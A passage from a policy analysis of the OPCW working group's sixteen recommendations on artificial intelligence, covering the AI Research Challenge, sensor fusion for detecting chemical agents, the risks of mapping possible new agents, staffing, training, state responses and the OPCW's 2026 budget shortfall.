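The OPCW had already begun paying for research of this kind. The OPCW (2024) launched its AI Research Challenge in July 2024, offering four teams up to €65,000 each, with money from the European Union and the United Kingdom. Members of the Scientific Advisory Board and Secretariat staff judged the proposals. The OPCW's terms asked for tools that could plausibly be used in future and excluded projects on its internal business processes. The winners, announced in *Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond to current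 and future chemical threats* (2025), all work on identifying chemicals or understanding their properties:

- The University of Alberta in Canada proposed *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025). The project would produce a reference library for recognising both known and unknown warfare agents.
- The Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research proposed *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025). Its models would also extract forensic details that could help investigators trace where a substance came from.
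- The Korea Military Academy proposed *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025). Organophosphorus compounds include many nerve agents and pesticides, and the data would help teams plan field missions.
- Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory proposed *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools capable of identifying unique chemical signatures* (2025). The tools would use mass spectrometry to help investigators compare samples of warfare agents.

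According to the OPCW, the projects were still unfinished in September 2025, and the teams' final reports were due by the end of the year. The working group's report appeared after that deadline but still describes what the Challenge "will provide", and its discussion of identification gives no performance figures from the four projects. The OPCW considered the projects worth funding, but the Challenge has not yet shown whether the tools work.

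Keunhong Jeong, a professor at the Korea Military Academy, took part in the Challenge, sat on the Board by 2025 and led the subgroup that wrote the chapter on identification. The chapter cites at least five papers that he co-wrote. Some overlap in roles is hard to avoid because few people know both AI and nerve agents, but it strengthens the case for having laboratories outside the projects test the results.

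### When a second sensor helps

Combining several instruments can also reduce mistakes. A program can merge their raw signals, selected features such as the positions of peaks, or the conclusions drawn separately from each instrument's data. The European Union's EU-SENSE project used probability theory to combine readings from fixed and mobile sensors into one estimate of the threat.

The benefit depends on whether the sensors make their mistakes independently. Suppose a dangerous agent is present in 1 of every 1,000 tests. A sensor detects it in 95 per cent of those cases, but it also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent is present after one alarm:

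(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019, or about 2 per cent.

As with the warning signs of misuse, most alarms are false because real cases are so rare. If a second sensor with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the calculation uses 0.95² and 0.05² instead. The probability rises to about 27 per cent. In 100,000 tests, the results would look like this:

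| Result | Alarms with the agent present | False alarms | Probability that the agent is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor raises an alarm | 95 | 4,995 | about 2% |
| Two independent sensors both raise an alarm | about 90 | about 250 | about 27% |
| Both raise an alarm, but the second always errs with the first | 95 | 4,995 | about 2% |

In the last case, the second sensor adds nothing because it always sounds when the first does. Requiring two independent sensors to agree also has a drawback, because it would miss about 10 of the 100 real cases, compared with 5 for a single sensor.

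The OPCW report recommends "orthogonal" sensors, which measure different physical or chemical properties, but it goes too far in stating that their failures are uncorrelated. Using different methods makes shared mistakes less likely, but humidity or smoke could still disturb two instruments at once. Two AI programs could also share an error if they used the same faulty predicted spectra, even when their data came from different instruments. The Secretariat would have to measure how often the sensors fail together in conditions like those its inspectors work in.

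The starting probability matters as well. If investigators already have good reason to think the chance is 1 in 10, a single alarm from the same sensor raises it to about 68 per cent. An alarm during a routine patrol and an alarm at the site of a reported attack should therefore lead to different conclusions.

### From a result to evidence

An OPCW finding can support an accusation against a government, and that government will look for weaknesses in the finding. A probability would be easy to attack if nobody could explain how the program produced it. The group wants AI-assisted analysis to meet the same strict performance standards as other verification work, and Subgroup 3 stressed in September that people should be able to explain and audit the systems. Someone might also try to make an AI detector classify a dangerous substance as harmless.

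One reasonable approach is for AI to suggest what a substance might be and for a laboratory to confirm or reject the suggestion. Chemists can compare the sample with a reference material for the proposed structure, so that the finding rests on a measurement others can repeat. This takes time, and for a rare agent someone must first make the reference material safely. In an emergency, a provisional identification may be enough to choose protective equipment or treatment, long before there is enough evidence for a formal finding.

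### Should the OPCW map possible new agents?

In Recommendation 14, the group asks the Secretariat to explore AI tools for mapping chemicals that resemble known warfare agents. The map could include predicted toxicity, stability and spectra, as well as possible new ways to make known agents from uncontrolled materials.

The defensive case for this work is good. Inspectors could have a new agent's spectrum in their library before anyone used the agent, and doctors and equipment makers could prepare for it. States Parties could see which chemicals might need adding to the Schedules. Without this work, the OPCW may not learn about a new agent until someone uses it in an attack.

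But the same map would be valuable to an attacker. Anyone who obtained a list that the Secretariat had checked and ranked would not have to sort through the software's many suggestions, so a more accurate map would also be more dangerous. Keeping it secret would be difficult too, because the OPCW's tenure policy brings in new inspectors every year and sends experienced ones home.

Much of the benefit also depends on sharing information. A predicted spectrum protects only people whose detectors contain it, and adding a chemical to the Schedules makes it public. Releasing spectra without the structures would be safer, but inverse modelling is designed to infer structures from spectra.

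Recommendation 14 does not specify who may see the results, where the Secretariat should keep them or when it should share them. The group's safeguards for AI systems deal mainly with information that governments supply, but these results would be secrets that the OPCW had created itself. The Secretariat should settle those rules before it runs the software, because it cannot undo a leak. It could start with the four entries from 2020, which are already public. Better estimates for them would help protect inspectors. Searching for unknown agents or new production routes is much riskier, and before it begins, the Secretariat should be able to name the detector, treatment or control that would change as a result.

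## Carrying out the sixteen recommendations

The working group's sixteen recommendations are not binding. Ten are addressed to the Secretariat and four to the OPCW as a whole. Recommendation 11 does not specify who should act, although it concerns training for Secretariat staff. Only Recommendation 16 is addressed to States Parties, along with the Secretariat. This range is narrow, because governments police chemical sales and can regulate software companies, while the OPCW, according to the report, has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

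The group did not define what would count as completing each task, so the last column below suggests a test.

| No. | What the group asks | Of whom | What would show it was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep monitoring AI and its effects on the Convention | OPCW | Dated assessments at regular intervals |
| 2 | Monitor automated laboratories and learn to assess them | OPCW | Results from a practical exercise |
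| 3 | Strengthen ties with outside bodies, including those concerned with AI safety | Secretariat | Joint work on chemical risks |
| 4 | List vendors of synthesis-planning software and alert them to the risks | Secretariat (list), OPCW (outreach) | A current list and a record of vendors contacted |
| 5 | Form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals | OPCW | Named partners |
| 6 | Draw up signs of AI misuse | OPCW | A list that national authorities use |
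| 7 | Build or buy a system to digitise declarations | Secretariat | A pilot with measured error rates |
| 8 | Find other verification tasks that AI could improve | Secretariat | A review that names the tasks |
| 9 | Evaluate or develop AI for identifying chemicals | Secretariat | Independent laboratory tests |
| 10 | Seek to hire AI specialists | Secretariat | Data scientists and engineers in post |
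| 11 | Train operational staff with AI-supported extended reality | Nobody named | Better performance in later live exercises |
| 12 | Simulate plants and incidents for training, including the training of robots and drones | Secretariat | Simulated plants in regular use |
| 13 | Provide a secure offline chatbot | Secretariat | Regular use, with checks on its answers |
| 14 | Explore AI tools for mapping chemicals similar to known agents | Secretariat | A decision on whether to proceed, with rules on access |
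| 15 | Help States Parties use AI safely and recognise its misuse | Secretariat | Courses, followed by changes in national practice |
| 16 | Pair States Parties that have more AI capability with those that have less | States Parties and Secretariat | Pairs working on a defined task |

### Monitoring and outside partners

Recommendation 1 leaves the method of monitoring open. Secretariat staff could write periodic assessments, the OPCW could convene experts, or the Board could form small groups on particular subjects. The group set no interval. Its evidence dates from 2025, so a yearly assessment seems a reasonable minimum.

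The Secretariat already had one tool for this, an AI-supported platform introduced in 2025 that scans scientific publications, patent filings and news, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Its main purpose is to find equipment the OPCW might find useful, which is different from looking for misuse. Patents are a poor source for learning whether a new chatbot can help a novice fix a failed reaction. AI developers and the institutes that test their models are more likely to know.

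Recommendation 3 could give the OPCW access to those people. Many important advances in AI come from outside chemistry, where the OPCW has less expertise. The group's survey of possible contacts includes the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which researches security risks from AI; Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which develops testing tools; and the Frontier Model Forum. The group also suggested that the OPCW contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse in chemistry. The OPCW wouldn't need the power to regulate, because other bodies would adopt and apply the standards.

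The group accepted that the OPCW cannot take part in every discussion. The OPCW would do best to start with bodies that test general-purpose models, because the group had little evidence about how those models affect chemical weapons risks.

### AI specialists

Recommendation 10 is that the Secretariat seek to hire AI experts, including data scientists and software engineers. Hotchkiss and Mousannif say one aim is to depend less on outsiders. Without such staff, the Secretariat would have to rely on a vendor's own account of how well a declaration system or chatbot worked, so it makes sense to hire at least a few specialists before any large purchase.

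Parts of the group's case for staffing and data governance rest on material from consultancies and vendors, which earn money from this kind of work. The basic argument doesn't depend on that material, since someone has to test a system before inspectors rely on it. But those sources are less reliable for judging how many people the OPCW needs or how elaborate its procedures should be.

The Secretariat has taken at least one step by creating a post for an AI Advisor, which Germany welcomed on 11 March in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (Korczynski, 2026). The report had come out only days before, so planning for the post probably began earlier. One adviser can help the Secretariat judge proposals, but building and maintaining the systems in the table would take a team.

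### Training inspectors in simulated plants

Extended reality covers virtual reality, in which a headset replaces what the wearer sees, and methods that add computer images to the real surroundings. The group wants the OPCW to use it for inspectors and for the Office of Special Missions, which handles the chemical weapons work in Syria.

In an exercise that met the group's requirements, a trainee would wear real protective equipment and carry a real detector while walking through a simulated plant. AI could introduce an unexpected event, such as a leak or an uncooperative manager, and change the scenario in response to the trainee's actions. An instructor could intervene at any point and would assess the trainee, and the software would add feedback. The system would also have to work offline, because a realistic model of a plant can contain confidential information.

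Simulation training would be most useful for events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Inspectors could also repeat a difficult inspection several times, with a different problem each time. The Secretariat was already adding virtual reality to its inspection work by March 2026 and could build on that. Between the October 2025 and March 2026 sessions of the Executive Council, it ran 30 courses for staff who conduct industry inspections, and 53 inspectors attended at least one. It could test the simulation in such courses by training some inspectors with it and some without, then having instructors who did not know who had used it grade both groups in the same live exercise.

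Simulation cannot replace training with live agents. A simulated detector gives whatever reading the programmer chose, whereas a real one may respond slowly or react to something harmless. Trainees also need to learn that their suits and decontamination procedures work when a mistake could injure them, which they cannot learn in a headset. Software that models the spread of a vapour badly could even teach them to stand in the wrong place. Simulated exercises are better suited to preparing inspectors for live training and keeping their skills fresh afterwards.

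Recommendation 12 combines two projects of very different difficulty. The first is to simulate chemical plants, production equipment and incidents for human trainees. The second is to train robots, drones and other autonomous vehicles using AI models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. The report's summary is more cautious than the recommendation, saying only that simulation "may in future" contribute to such machines. The Secretariat could build the simulated plants first, since inspectors would benefit from them even if the second project failed.

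### A chatbot without an internet connection

The chatbot in Recommendation 13 would translate and summarise documents, draft reports and emails, and answer questions about files staff give it. Inspectors could use it to look up how a device works or how a plant makes a particular chemical. It could also help the Secretariat choose equipment to buy.

The group wants the AI tool on an air-gapped system, and the OPCW has good reason to be careful. In the five months before March 2026, the Secretariat blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. But isolation makes some of the proposed tasks awkward. Staff would have to move a drafted email to another computer before sending it, and each transfer between the two systems could leak a secret or bring in malicious software. The OPCW would also need a model it could run on its own machines, and staff would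 have to update it by hand. It would make sense to keep confidential work on the isolated system and use something simpler for routine correspondence.

The chatbot's errors would matter most in the field, where an inspector who asks how to operate a detector needs the correct passage from the manual. The chatbot should therefore show its source with every answer. The group considers staff training essential, and the training should include examples of convincing but wrong answers.

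The Secretariat could try such a system on the 34 boxes of documents, containing more than 50,000 pages, that Syrian officials handed over in January 2026. The Director-General told the Executive Council that staff had scanned all the pages and that OPCW experts were analysing them, but he did not mention using AI. Translation and search could speed up the first reading, with experts checking anything that might become evidence. The chatbot and the system for processing declarations would both use these functions, so the Secretariat could save money by planning the two together.

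### Helping governments

Recommendation 15 is to train and advise States Parties on current AI capabilities, how to recognise misuse, and how to use AI safely in chemical research and production. The programme would also teach governments how to organise, protect and control access to their data, and how to use AI simulations in emergency planning. The group gives priority to core data governance and training to recognise misuse. These priorities are sound because a country with scattered or unreliable records would get little from AI software, and its customs officers might encounter misuse at any time.

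The OPCW could teach much of this at events it already holds. Its annual meeting of National Authorities, the government offices responsible for carrying out the Convention, drew more than 200 delegates from 141 countries in November 2025, and AI was among the priorities.

A national authority could start before any new programme exists:

- It could list the chemical records it holds, make someone responsible for each set and decide who may see them.
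- It could submit its next declaration in the standard format.
- It could meet customs, police and the largest chemical suppliers to discuss the group's four signs of misuse, and agree whom a worried supplier should call.

None of these steps requires AI. In countries that still lack laws to enforce the Convention, passing those laws is more urgent, because officials who recognise misuse also need the power to stop it.

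Under Recommendation 16, the Secretariat would pair a country that has advanced AI capabilities with one whose capabilities are still emerging. The partners would share training, technical help and good practice. The pairing follows the example of the OPCW's laboratory twinning, in which an experienced laboratory helps another to improve. Laboratories can aim to pass the OPCW's proficiency tests, but AI partners would have to set their own goal, such as producing a complete declaration from electronic records with fewer errors than the year before.

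Pairing governments is also more delicate than pairing laboratories, because the less experienced partner might come to depend on the other's software or expose confidential industrial data to the other. The partners could avoid much of this by practising on invented declarations and choosing tools that the less experienced partner can maintain without help.

### Official responses since March 2026

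On 10 March 2026, the Director-General told the Executive Council that the report still needed formal adoption by the Scientific Advisory Board and then his endorsement. It is unclear whether either step followed. The Board was due to meet in May 2026. The previous year, the OPCW had published the Director-General's response to the Board's April session by June. No formal response to the AI report had been found by early December 2026, though one may exist. Since March, Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss ambassador, has succeeded him as Director-General.

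The Executive Council discussed the subject at its March session but recorded no decision on the recommendations. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) notes a briefing on the working group and statements by 18 delegations, including China, Russia and the United States. No decision is known from the Council's later sessions either, or from the November 2026 Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members.

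European governments responded positively in March. Germany welcomed the report and said AI could find patterns in large amounts of data, including data the Secretariat already holds. Speaking for the EU and 13 other countries in *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) welcomed the work on AI's risks and opportunities. Rampling, speaking for the United Kingdom in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, welcomed the Board's recommendations on emerging technologies and asked for more industry inspections.

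India (2026) was more reserved: its delegation took note of the recommendations and stressed international cooperation in peaceful science, without discrimination between countries. The proposals to monitor vendors and users could conflict with this aim, because checks designed to stop weapon makers could also keep chemists in poorer countries from using the software.

China has also emphasised access. At a workshop in Hangzhou in early September 2026, Vice Minister Xie Yuansheng offered to help develop shared AI tools for the prohibition of chemical weapons and to help developing countries gain digital skills, according to EHangzhou's *China to promote intl cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). The offer would suit Recommendations 15 and 16, but it would be easier to judge if China said which tools it would share and who would control the data.

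The Hangzhou workshop covered the same subject as the OPCW's June 2025 workshop in Shanghai, the use of AI in chemical safety and security. Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026) reports that the OPCW's annual Seoul workshop on the peaceful use of chemistry, held between the two in June 2026, focused on AI for the first time. These meetings are evidence of continuing outreach, which Recommendations 3, 5 and 15 call for, but they do not show that the OPCW has adopted the recommendations, because it was already holding such events before the report appeared.

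Some people outside government want more. Before the working group had finished, AiXist (2025), a consortium concerned with AI and existential risks, called for proactive measures against AI-driven threats. The reporting hotline that Urbina and his colleagues proposed would also go further than any of the sixteen recommendations.

### Paying for it

The group gave no costs or deadlines and did not rank the sixteen recommendations. An annex to the report contains a chart for assigning responsibility for AI projects, but the projects would still need money for staff. States Parties had approved the OPCW's budget for 2026 and 2027 by December 2025, three months before the recommendations came out. Unless they revise that budget, any substantial new spending will have to come from savings, voluntary contributions or the budget for 2028.

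Voluntary contributions have already paid for much of the OPCW's work on AI, including the working group and the AI Research Challenge. The Challenge offered up to €260,000 in total, about 0.3 per cent of one year's OPCW budget. Such funding can pay for a pilot or a workshop, but it is less suitable for permanent staff and computer systems, which need money every year.

By November 2026 the OPCW was struggling to pay for its existing work. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had missed payments. Dallafior told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the destruction of banned munitions in Syria was at risk.

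In *Time To Fund the OPCW*, Erath (2026) published a letter in which Gregory Koblentz and 18 other experts put the unpaid American contribution for 2026 at $17 million. If that debt was unchanged by November, it made up about three-quarters of the shortfall. The letter also quotes the OPCW's financial advisers, who warned of the "unprecedented circumstance" of cancelling or postponing routine inspections. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) argues that the loss of American support endangers work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

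The American money for the working group came before this crisis, so the arrears did not prevent the assessment. No published figure shows how much the arrears have reduced funding for the AI work that was supposed to follow. New software would have to compete for money with inspections, which were under pressure even before the crisis worsened. The Secretariat carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025 and planned 210 for 2026, but the Director-General had warned in March that it might not complete them all. The United Kingdom wants the number restored to 241, the figure planned for 2027.

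Some of the recommendations could still go ahead on a small budget. The Secretariat could compile the list of vendors, draft the signs of misuse and talk to institutes that test AI models, mostly with the staff it has. A small trial of the declaration system would cost more, but States Parties need its results before they pay for a full version. Extended reality and robot training can wait until the OPCW can afford its inspections.
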